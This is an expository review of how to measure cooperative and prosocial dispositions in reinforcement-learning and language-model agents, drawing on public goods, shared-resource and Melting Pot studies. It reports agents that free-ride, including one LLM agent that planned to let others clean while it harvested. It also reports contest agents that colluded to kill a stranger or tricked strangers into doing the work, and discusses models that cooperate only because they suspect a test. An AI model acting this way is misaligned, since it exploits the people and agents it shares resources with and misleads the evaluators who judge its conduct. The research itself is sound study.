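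*Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023) found that two general preferences, one for cooperating and one for punishing, capture people's behaviour across many paid games. The two aversions that Hughes and colleagues built into agents divide similarly, with one leading to giving and the other to fining. In a game with a fining beam, an agent can show restraint because it is willing to cooperate or because its companions are willing to punish, so agreement between its restraint and cleaning scores is most informative when the beam is switched off.

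## Do these measures work for agents built on language models?

The agents in the earlier sections started with random actions and learned how their games worked from reward, but an agent built on a large language model gets the rules in words. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues told every agent that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. A grid-world learner may need hundreds of episodes to discover this, so lack of skill is a less likely explanation when a language model eats the last apple in a patch.

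Language models also have knowledge that a grid-world learner lacks, because their training text includes descriptions of public goods experiments, with the textbook solution and the way people usually play. They can give reasons for their choices. No reward adjusts their behaviour during the game, so points affect their choices only because the prompt mentions them. The experimenter's wording therefore partly replaces the reward function.

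### Scoring decisions made in words

Much of this work follows GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Groups of language-model agents fish a lake, graze a pasture or run factories that pollute a river, and each agent decides every round how much to take or produce. Its scores include survival time (how long the resource lasts) and over-use (how often an agent takes more than its share of a sustainable harvest).

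Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If four take 10 and the fifth takes 20, the lake recovers to only 80, and one decision in five counts as over-use. The over-use rate would be the same if the fifth agent had taken 11. Like the group measures for Harvest, survival time can't show which agent was responsible.

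*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises GovSim's main result as most groups failing to preserve the shared resource. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models depleted it despite good intentions, which is a reason not to interpret over-use as selfishness.

Contribution is simpler to score. In versions of the linear public goods game, researchers count the tokens an agent gives to a common project. The rules fix how much the agent loses by giving each token, so researchers don't have to estimate the loss, as they would for an agent that cleans instead of collecting apples.

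### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without such sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied each group's total by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target.

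Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted giving 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average tokens given (of 20) | Free-riding decisions | Rounds in the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% |
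| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The first four models are ordinary ones and the rest are reasoning models. The other figures are averages over five runs. People in the experiment this one is based on gave 18.3 tokens.

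The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models become free-riders fits o1-mini and o1-preview much better than o3-mini. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed amount of around 10 tokens. Its average contribution rose with effort, but its agents also free-rode more often at high effort. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference between them and the other models may partly reflect how OpenAI trained them.

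The agents also faced different incentives, because they chose their own groups. In a group of seven, a token returns 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to the agent that gives it, so giving all 20 leaves it 15.4 tokens worse off. If the other six members each spend one token on punishing a free-rider, it loses 18 tokens, more than it saved by not giving. Llama's agents spent nearly every round in the group that allowed punishment, while o1-mini's agents spent most rounds in the group without sanctions. Llama's agents seldom punished anyone, but they could still have given out of self-interest, to avoid punishment or earn rewards. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of a tendency to give, because it chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time and still never free-rode.

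### The community-project wording

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave Llama and o1-mini a prompt that kept the same rules but described the game as a community project in which "community members" made "investments". Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of decisions, while Llama still never free-rode. They conclude that the wording "did not significantly alter the core behaviors".

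This is reasonable if it means that the two models kept their ranking, since o1-mini still free-rode in nearly half its decisions. It is much less convincing as a claim about the amount of free-riding, which fell by a third. The paper reports no significance test, and the new figure comes from one run of 105 decisions. The agents saw what the others had given in earlier rounds, so one agent's choice could affect many later ones. That makes the run closer to one observation than to 105, so it can't show whether the wording mattered.

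Four other single runs suggest that the fall was not just chance. The experimenters kept the 20 tokens but changed the multiplier or the punishment rules, and o1-mini free-rode in 67 to 90% of decisions. The result for the community wording is well outside that range, although some of the spread may come from the changed rules.

Even if the effect is real, the story may not have caused it. When agents chose a group, the new prompt also included a hint to cooperate: it asked them to consider the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". Separating the effects of the story and the hint would take several runs of the community story without the hint, and several of the original wording with it.

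### Giving that ignores the stakes

If an agent gives to help its group, the amount it gives should depend on how much the gift achieves. Llama gave between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens whether the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. It was giving nearly everything, so it had little room to give more as the multiplier rose.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this more directly with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and doesn't get them back. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

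Players who all pay their share keep 20 units each, whatever the value of *p*. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep 4 units at *p* = 0.9 and 36 at *p* = 0.1. At low risk, the group is therefore better off on average if nobody pays, though very cautious players might pay anyway. At *p* = 0 there is no catastrophe, so a contribution reduces the giver's payoff and helps nobody.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in games played by six copies of the same model. Four of the five gave about as much at zero risk as at any other risk level. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at every positive risk. The table shows the average number of units each player gave under the original prompt and two variants. The neutral prompt removed phrases such as "climate account" and the statement that the group "must" reach the target. The other variant also stated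 that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral prompt | No risk, own payoff stated as goal | 10% risk, own payoff stated | 90% risk, own payoff stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
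| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped giving at zero risk once they had an explicit selfish goal, so they could act on the fact that there was nothing to protect. Without a stated goal, they seem to have treated contributing an equal share as what was expected. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the selfish goal and no group goal, so we can't tell whether the models responded to the goal's selfishness or just to having a clear goal.

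Counting contributions would also misrank these models. Grok 4.20 gave almost everything it had, and its groups lost 80% of the payoff they could have earned. When it played with five scripted partners that gave the maximum every round, it gave another 16 units per game after the outcome was settled. The prompt did not show the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of this extra giving. Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players doing this each give 90% of an equal share, but their combined 108 units miss the target, and Qwen's groups succeeded in only 2% of games.

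### When a selfish agent would also hold back

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied restraint in a game where they could calculate the self-interested baseline. Four copies of a model play electricity users that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each has surplus power by day and needs power at night. It can store energy, give some to the reserve, draw from the reserve or cut its demand. The researchers prompt each agent to keep its own service running. They mention that heavy use can reduce the group's future capacity, but they do not ask agents to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents can't communicate or see what the others withdrew.

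A reserve at level *S* with capacity *K* gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) per round, where *r* sets the speed of renewal. The gain is largest at half capacity, where it equals *rK*/4. The experimenters varied *r* so that the group's normal demand ranged from 80% to 120% of this maximum. They then scored each run by its *reserve gap*:

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(0,\;S^{*}_t - S_t)}{S^{*}_t}$$

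Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the level at the end of round *t*, and *S\*<sub>t</sub>* is half the reserve's capacity at that time. If half capacity is 30 units and the reserve ends half the rounds at 15 and the rest above 30, the gap is 0.25. The score reflects how far the reserve falls below half capacity and for how long, which GovSim's survival time doesn't.

The last two rows of the table show calculated results for self-interested users that consider only their own service and discount it by 5% or 10% for each round of delay:

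| Demand as a share of maximum renewal | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested, 5% discount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, 10% discount | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The models preserved the reserve when renewal could cover demand and drained it when renewal could not. Patient self-interested users would have preserved it in all four conditions because they would need it later, and so would a planner serving the whole group. A gap of zero therefore can't distinguish an agent that cares about the others from a selfish one that plans ahead.

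A large gap is also hard to interpret as selfishness, because the models harmed their own later service. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call it a coordination failure, because the available actions allowed a better outcome for everyone. They say that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the resource renews and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same result. The baselines are approximate, because they cover only users that follow a fixed pattern of use and face no final round.

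High reasoning effort reduced Gemini's over-use at 120% demand, where its gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but barely changed the gaps of the other two models. In the public goods game, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed less than the ordinary models. Both results would make sense if reasoning sometimes leads a model to act more in its own interest, which favours free-riding in the public goods game and restraint in the shared-resource game, but two games with different models are thin evidence for this.

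### Cleaning and harvesting with hidden rules

Guo and colleagues tested newer models in their versions of Cleanup and Harvest: GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each team of five copies of one model played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and the agents kept notes between trials. The experimenters repeated this on three maps.

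To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, they calculated the *effective number of cleaners*, 1/∑*s<sub>i</sub>*², where *s<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s share of the cells cleaned. Five equal shares give 5. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% give 1/0.30, or about 3.3. This effective number fell over the trials for nearly every model.

A fall can mean that some agents began to free-ride, or that the team divided the work sensibly, so Guo and colleagues also checked the total amount of cleaning. Claude and Gemma teams kept cleaning about as much and their returns held up, which suggests division of labour. The two GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Free-riding is the more likely explanation for these teams, and one agent wrote in its notes that it planned to rely on the others' cleaning while it harvested.

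Skill still matters, because agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which waste. In the first trial, Claude's teams cleared their first cell after about 20 steps, compared with about 320 for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B. That model cleaned more in later trials, probably because it had learned the tools rather than because it had become more cooperative.

When one Claude agent played Cleanup with four other models, it kept cleaning as its companions did less. Its return was far below that of agents in all-Claude teams, while the companions that cleaned least gained most. Guo and colleagues conclude that the cooperator loses by cooperating, but this comparison does not establish that. An all-Claude team has more cleaners, so each member does better whether or not it cleans. To know whether cleaning lowered Claude's return, we would need to compare that return with what Claude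 would have got in the same mixed team by only harvesting.

That return might have been even lower if Claude had not cleaned, since in the Schelling diagram for this game a lone cleaner earned more by cleaning than by not cleaning. Claude's cleaning helped the group, which collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, and it may also have been the best choice for Claude.

### Recognising the game and following the prompt

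A model that recognises a famous experiment may repeat what it has read about that experiment. It might give nothing because textbooks identify that as the rational choice, or give an equal share because people often do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues began one of their prompts by telling agents that they were in a public goods game. When they classified the agents' reasons, they found that the group that drifted towards defection referred to textbook-style strategies in 36% of its contribution decisions.

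Leaving a game's name out of the prompt may do little to stop a model from recognising it. When Huynh and colleagues used a neutral prompt that omitted the name, contributions at zero risk hardly changed. The models may have recognised the game's structure, or they may have contributed an equal share for some other reason. Guo and colleagues called one of their games "Clean Up" in the prompt but drew its tool rules from more than 57 million possibilities, so a model can't have memorised the solution. It could still recognise Clean Up as a test of free-riding. *Draining the Energy Commons* sets the classic game in an electricity network, which probably makes it harder to recognise.

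The prompt also affects what a score can mean. Guo and colleagues' prompt told agents that only the apples they ate themselves would count. An agent that then cleans less may be selfish, or it may be following instructions. For the Schelling diagrams, the experimenters made GPT-6-Luna cooperate or defect just by adding a few sentences about whose apples it cared about. A score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and the same model could score differently with another operator's prompt.

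Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, made this dependence part of the measurement. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in three repeated games. Half the prompts used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Each model described a strategy and then wrote it as code. The researchers ran the code on all 5,461 histories that three other players can produce over the first rounds of a seven-round game, and compared how often the two kinds of strategy cooperated.

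This resembles the test that McKee and colleagues ran with built-in SVOs, except that the known difference here is an instruction. The gap between the two kinds of strategy was smallest for Gemini in all three games. For Claude and Gemini, it was also much smaller in the shared-resource game than in the public goods and collective-risk games. A restraint score would therefore be less informative about these two models' instructions than a contribution score. The gap may be smaller in the shared-resource game because a collapse also hurts selfish players, so a selfish strategy may include some restraint.

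Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied whichever combination of model and instruction had earned more. Larger groups moved towards mostly selfish strategies and low total returns. Even if a model cooperates reliably when asked to, we can't predict how it will behave in use without knowing what its users will ask for.

A model might also cooperate because it suspects it is being tested, much as people in the earlier Cleanup study cleaned more when others could identify them. Numbered rounds, tokens and a fixed reply format are good reasons to suspect a test, and Huynh and colleagues' selfish prompt described a paid experiment. The main comparisons in these studies don't vary how much the situation looks like a test. An experimenter could put the same choice into an ordinary task, such as sharing computing time with other users' agents, and see whether the model takes more. Searching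 a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested would also help, but a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Can stated reasons settle the motive?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' explanations into categories. Models in the increasingly cooperative group gave cooperative arguments for 91.5% of their contribution decisions, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini, the model that drifted towards defection. This difference suggests different motives but may not be direct evidence of them.

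But economic reasons, such as increasing one's own payoff, were common in both groups, at 86% and 92%. One Llama agent gave all 20 tokens, explaining that this would raise the project's earnings and therefore the agent's own. In a group of seven, however, a contribution returns less than a quarter of its value to the giver, so it lowers the giver's earnings unless it brings rewards or leads others to give more. The agent's explanation is consistent with generosity, strategy or confusion. Motives are similarly hard to identify when people give to computers in public goods experiments.

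A model may also give its reason after making its choice. The reply format for the community-project version puts the number of tokens before the explanation, so an ordinary model has already written the number when it writes its reason. Guo and colleagues put the explanation before the action, which is better, but the model may still not act on its reason. One of their GLM-5.3-Flash agents planned in its notes to clear waste early in the next trial and then cleared none, though it may have tried and failed.

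Huynh and colleagues checked for gaps between what models can work out and what they do by asking them, in separate calls, whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A very cautious player could do the same without being inconsistent, but a model's answers still don't reliably predict its behaviour.

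Stated reasons are more useful when treated as predictions to test. Claude's agents stopped sparing apples in Harvest after noting that rivals ate whatever they left. If that was their real reason, they should start sparing apples again when placed with agents that also hold back, and should keep eating quickly if only the wording of the prompt changes.

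## Which tests can separate a prosocial disposition from other explanations?

An agent that spares apples or cleans a river may be prosocial, or it may be avoiding fines, drawing companions into cleaning, protecting its own future harvest, or playing badly. These explanations lead to different predictions about its behaviour when the situation changes, so an experimenter can test each one by changing one part of the situation at a time. For example, if fines keep the agent from eating the last apples, it should start eating them once nobody can fine it.

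Learning should be off during most of these tests, because an agent that keeps learning adapts to the test, and its behaviour comes to reflect the reward there rather than the tendency it had beforehand. But an agent with a fixed policy can respond only to differences that mattered in training. For example, if it always trained with a fining beam, it may keep avoiding fines in a game where the beam no longer works. The experimenter therefore also has to vary the conditions during training and let the agent observe which ones apply.

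### Buttons that affect only the other agent

Hughes and colleagues built the three button games described earlier as grid-world versions of the dictator game, with the two agents in separate rooms. The agent with the button can press it at any time, and the episode ends when no apples are left.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the presser's room | Moves the presser's uneaten apples to the other room | Those averse to being ahead |
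| Give apples | Twice as many in the presser's room | Adds apples to the other room, at no loss to the presser | Those averse to being ahead |
| Take apples | Twice as many in the other room | Removes the other agent's uneaten apples, at no gain to the presser | Those averse to being behind |

In these games nothing regrows, the other agent can't reciprocate, and no agent can use a beam to punish another, so selfish agents did not press the button. Giving in Dictate apples is therefore much harder to explain by self-interest than cleaning a river is.

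When an agent presses the button also matters. If an agent starts Dictate apples with 20 apples and presses after eating 8, the other agent gets 12. An agent that wants an equal split should press after eating 10, and one that wants the other to have everything should press immediately.

An unskilled agent can appear to give, because an agent that acts at random will eventually press the button. The experimenter can check for this by leaving the other room empty. If the agent presses just as often when nobody is there, its presses are not evidence of a prosocial disposition.

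Even a deliberate press doesn't show that the agent wants the other to do well. The agents that gave apples away had a built-in dislike of earning more than their companion, and destroying their own apples would also have reduced their lead. A fourth game, with a button that only destroys the agent's own apples, would separate the two preferences. An agent that wants the other to have more apples should not press the button, while one that dislikes being ahead might.

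The button games are also weak tests of restraint or work. An agent may give apples away when doing so takes one press, yet never learn that cleaning a distant river helps the others.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn habits that work only within their group. The Melting Pot protocol tests whether they still cooperate with new partners. Researchers train a *focal population* on a game, then place some of its members among agents they have never met, the *background population* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022, *Melting Pot 2.0*). Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The main score is the focal agents' average return.

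An agent that cooperates only because its usual companions reciprocate should behave differently among strangers that don't. The practice scenarios for Clean Up in a 2023 contest included strangers that always help, strangers that free-ride, strangers that take turns, and several kinds of reciprocator. Among reciprocators, even a selfish agent should clean, because this gets others to clean too. Among altruists, even a prosocial agent may clean little, because the river is already clean. Cleaning among free-riders is the most informative, provided that the agent's own share of the extra apples is worth less than what it gives up by cleaning.

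*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition on this protocol. The final phase tested entries from 23 teams in 51 new scenarios across four games, with 80 episodes per scenario, and 8 teams beat the best earlier baseline. The contest's working definition of cooperative intelligence was the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But the contest ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns, and teams with high focal returns often left the strangers with poor ones.

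In a game about claiming territory, two focal agents worked together to kill the only stranger and then shared the space. An observer who looked only at how the two treated each other would have called them cooperative.

In one Clean Up scenario, the strangers cleaned the river if a focal agent started to. The focal agents recognised one another by lining up at certain places on the map, then got the strangers to start cleaning and switched to eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues note that this need not be bad for the group, since somebody does clean the river. But the focal agents cleaned at first to get the strangers to take over, and a test that stopped after the first few cleaned cells would have counted this as generosity.

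The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand, so the agents were not learned. In Clean Up they lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others only harvested. A cleaner left the river when it had seen no waste for 20 steps, or when it had recently seen enough other players in the water. It went back only after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple. These agents could clean many cells, but after the first trip their behavioural preparedness (the number of apples in view when they left to clean) would have been zero.

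*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest to estimate each entry's prosocial abilities. It used labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven of them. The model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven probabilities, one for each demand. Each probability is the entry's ability θ for that demand if the scenario includes it, and a base chance ρ if it doesn't. With ρ = 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6, the predicted score is 0.95<sup>7</sup> = 0.70 in a scenario with none of the demands, and 0.6 × 0.95<sup>6</sup> = 0.44 in one that demands only reciprocity.

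The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did well where the scenarios required no prosocial ability. Some lower-scoring entries did better at reciprocity and following conventions. This is good evidence that the contest score did not measure cooperativeness. The estimated abilities don't measure a disposition either, because Tešić and colleagues infer them from the focal agents' own returns. An entry that tricked reciprocators into cleaning would earn a high return, so its estimated reciprocity could be high.

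To judge how agents treat strangers, we need to measure the strangers' returns. Agapiou and colleagues suggest reporting these returns as a secondary measure, along with how evenly any benefit or harm is spread among the strangers. Poor results among strangers are ambiguous, since an agent may be willing to cooperate but fail to recognise what the strangers are doing.

### Changing the incentives

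Turning off the fining beam tests whether fines explain an agent's restraint. Hughes and colleagues, whose Harvest groups relied on fines, do not report a run with the beam disabled. If the agents that received the fines had trained in games both with and without a beam, we could compare how often they ate last apples in each. If they did so much more often without the beam, that would mean fines had been holding them back. Agents may crowd together more when the beam is off and come across more last apples, so the comparison should use how often they ate a last apple when they had the chance.

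A small rise would not prove concern for others, because a selfish agent may also spare apples for its own later use. Concern is still possible if the rise is large. An agent that used the beam to protect a patch for the group may stop sparing apples without it, because others will now eat them.

Hiding players' identities, as in the anonymous condition of the human Cleanup study, tests whether agents cooperate for the sake of reputation or only with particular partners. The contest teams' agents recognised one another by their behaviour, so giving every player the same colour would not have hidden who was on which team. In the territory game, the winning entry's agents fired a beam in a set sequence at the start and treated any neighbour that did not as an outsider. Placing one agent among only strangers is safer, because it then has no insiders to recognise.

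Varying the cost of cleaning and the number of beneficiaries gives a rough estimate of how much an agent cares. The difficulty is that a larger group usually reduces the cleaner's own share of the apples, which changes the selfish calculation too. The experimenter can avoid this by adding spectators, players that never pick apples but earn points as apples grow. Suppose that each step of cleaning makes the agent miss 0.3 apples and brings it back 0.1, and gives each of *k* other players 0.1 points. If the agent values each point of another player's reward at *w* times its own, it should clean when

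$$0.1 + 0.1\,w\,k > 0.3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w\,k > 2 .$$

A selfish agent (*w* = 0) never cleans, however many spectators there are. An agent with *w* = 0.2 starts cleaning when *k* exceeds 10. We can estimate an agent's *w* by raising the number of spectators step by step and noting when it starts cleaning.

An agent may care about spectators even if their number doesn't affect its behaviour. The reward angle that McKee and colleagues built into their agents compares an agent's reward with the average reward of the others, and adding spectators who gain the same amount leaves that average unchanged. To test such agents, the experimenter has to vary how much reward an agent loses by cleaning or how much each player gains.

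The opposite change is to keep the other players in the orchard but give them no points for the apples they pick. A selfish agent's incentives stay the same, because the others still take as many apples as before, but its cleaning no longer helps them. An agent that cleans to benefit others should therefore clean less. The test works only if the agent can see what the others earn, as the agents in Hughes and colleagues' study could.

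### Measuring effect instead of action

Counts of actions can go wrong even when all the incentives are known. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) introduces a Social Contribution Index for Cleanup, which treats an agent as a pure cleaner at 1 and a pure harvester at 0:

$$SCI = \frac{E + \varepsilon}{E + A + 2\varepsilon}$$

Here *E* is the number of times the agent chose to clean, *A* is the number of apples it collected, and ε is presumably a small constant that prevents division by zero. An agent that does nothing all episode scores 0.5. An agent that cleans 100 times and collects 300 apples scores about 0.25, but if its companions clean so little that it finds only 10 apples, it scores 0.91 for the same amount of cleaning. An agent that fires its cleaning beam at the grass and collects no apples scores nearly 1.

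The alternative is to ask how much better off the others are because of this agent. We run the game with agent *i*, then run it again with the same companions but with a self-interested agent in its place, and compare what the companions earn:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i} R^j \,\Big|\, \pi_i,\pi_{-i}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i} R^j \,\Big|\, \pi_i^{\text{self}},\pi_{-i}\Big]$$

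Here π<sub>−i</sub> is the companions' policies, which stay fixed, and π<sub>i</sub><sup>self</sup> is the policy of the self-interested replacement. In the same runs, the replacement's own return minus the agent's is the return the agent gave up.

Suppose four companions collect 100, 110, 90 and 100 apples when agent A plays, and 60, 70, 60 and 70 when a selfish agent takes its place. The totals are 400 and 260, so A's effect on the companions is +140 apples. If A collects 80 apples itself and the replacement collects 110, A gave up 30 apples and the others gained 140.

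If A had collected more than the replacement, the replacement would have been a poor baseline, because a competent selfish agent could have copied A. The experimenter should therefore train the replacement on its own reward against these companions until it stops improving.

Some published measures are similar to this one. Agapiou and colleagues' background return is the first of the two terms, but without the second we can't tell whether the strangers did badly because of the focal agents or because the scenario was hard. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) also compares returns when one policy replaces another. One of its scores is the return a partner gets by cooperating with an agent, minus the return it gets by defecting against the same agent. This score measures whether the agent makes cooperation worthwhile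 for its partner.

The replacement measure does not identify motive, and incompetent agents can score well on it. An agent that barely harvests leaves more apples than a competent selfish one, so its companions earn more and Δ is positive. The measure therefore needs a competence check. It should also cover several kinds of group, because the result depends on the companions. If they always clean enough by themselves, even an agent that cleans constantly has an effect near zero.

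### Outcomes and intentions

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a related problem, how an agent should decide whether its partner is cooperating. Their agents judge this only from their own rewards. An agent cooperates while its total reward is above a threshold that it would normally reach with a cooperative partner, and defects when the total falls below it. This worked well in a version of Pong where a player loses 2 points when the other player scores one.

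They then changed the penalty so that a score cost the other player 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average harm was the same, but an agent could now face a selfish partner for a long time before losing anything. In games of 1,000 steps, defectors exploited the agents that looked at rewards. They were much less able to exploit agents that estimated the expected consequences of each move as their partner made it.

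| Return against a defector, relative to defecting oneself | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that judge by rewards received | −4.6 | −12.2 |
| Agents that judge by expected consequences | −5.2 | −3.1 |

Peysakhovich and Lerer also describe an experiment in which a person divides money by choosing one of two dice. One die usually gives a fair split and the other an unfair one. Someone who chose the fair die but had bad luck looks selfish if judged by the outcome. People in the experiment relied heavily on the outcome of the roll, so human judgement is not a reliable way to correct this error. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents should combine information about outcomes and intentions.

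The replacement measure has the same problem when it uses only a few episodes. Averaging over many episodes removes the luck but doesn't account for what the agent could have known. An agent may eat the last apple in a patch because the rest of the patch was out of view, and its companions lose as much as if it had known the apple was the last. A grid-world version of the dice would help. One button would deliver apples to the other room nine times in ten, and another would do so one time in ten. The experimenter would score which button the agent presses, regardless of whether the apples arrive.

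Peysakhovich and Lerer use "intention" to mean the expected effect of an action, not its motive. An agent that cleans to get reciprocators to do the same can also expect its cleaning to benefit everyone. To distinguish it from an agent that cares about others, we still need to test both with companions that do not reciprocate.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Each test so far checks one explanation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to handle all of them together, by searching for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour close to the best available. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that an agent in a group of *n* maximises

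$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k ,$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is what the agent wants for itself and λ<sub>i</sub> is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, an agent with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and a negative λ means that it wants others to do badly.

Suppose cleaning gives each companion 0.4 points, and an agent cleans when it loses 0.1 points overall by doing so, but not when the loss is 0.3. Under this model, its λ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. But an agent with λ = 0 that likes cleaning, and values it at 0.2 points, would do the same. Both reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly, and more observations of the same situation would not tell them apart.

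Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. Even if we know every agent's altruism, we can't distinguish the true rewards by observing one group from versions that, for instance, also reward an agent for entering a region and penalise it for leaving. They propose observing the same agents in different groups, since a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour in one group may fail in another. If each agent appears in two groups that are different enough, its own rewards can be determined up to a constant, and not knowing the altruism levels adds no further ambiguity. This doesn't take many agents, since three can form three different pairs.

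They tested the method on randomly generated games and on a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* with antisocial chefs, and reported that it accurately recovered both the rewards and the altruism levels. When they instead tried to build altruistic agents from estimates that confused rewards with altruism levels, some of those agents worked against the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to repeated public goods games.

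Some of the method's assumptions are doubtful for agents in Harvest and Cleanup. The model assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which would be wrong for the contest agents that helped insiders and killed strangers. It also assumes that agents know what the others want. One of the two inference methods does not require agents to act rationally, but no method can infer that an agent prefers a clean river if it never discovered how to clean.

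### How demanding is the game?

Cooperation is stronger evidence of a prosocial disposition in a game where weak concern for others is not enough to produce it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures how much concern a game requires by letting agents share their rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate.

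In the linear public goods game from the first section, we can calculate it exactly. A player who contributes one token loses 1 − *a* itself, and its *n* − 1 companions gain *a* each. After sharing, the change in its reward is

$$-s(1-a) + (1-s)\,a = a - s ,$$

so it should contribute whenever *s* is below *a*. With *a* = 0.4, the self-interest level is 0.4.

In grid games, the threshold value of *s* has to be estimated by experiment. The researchers used the training runs described earlier, in which seven selfish agents shared more and more of their reward, and chose the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. They estimated this value at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up.

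At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent values a companion's apple about two fifths as much as its own in Commons Harvest, and half as much in Clean Up. With six companions, these weights correspond to λ values of about 2.4 and 3 on Villin and Dimitrakakis's scale. An agent that weighs the others' average reward equally with its own (λ = 1) therefore falls well short of the requirement in either game and could easily look selfish.

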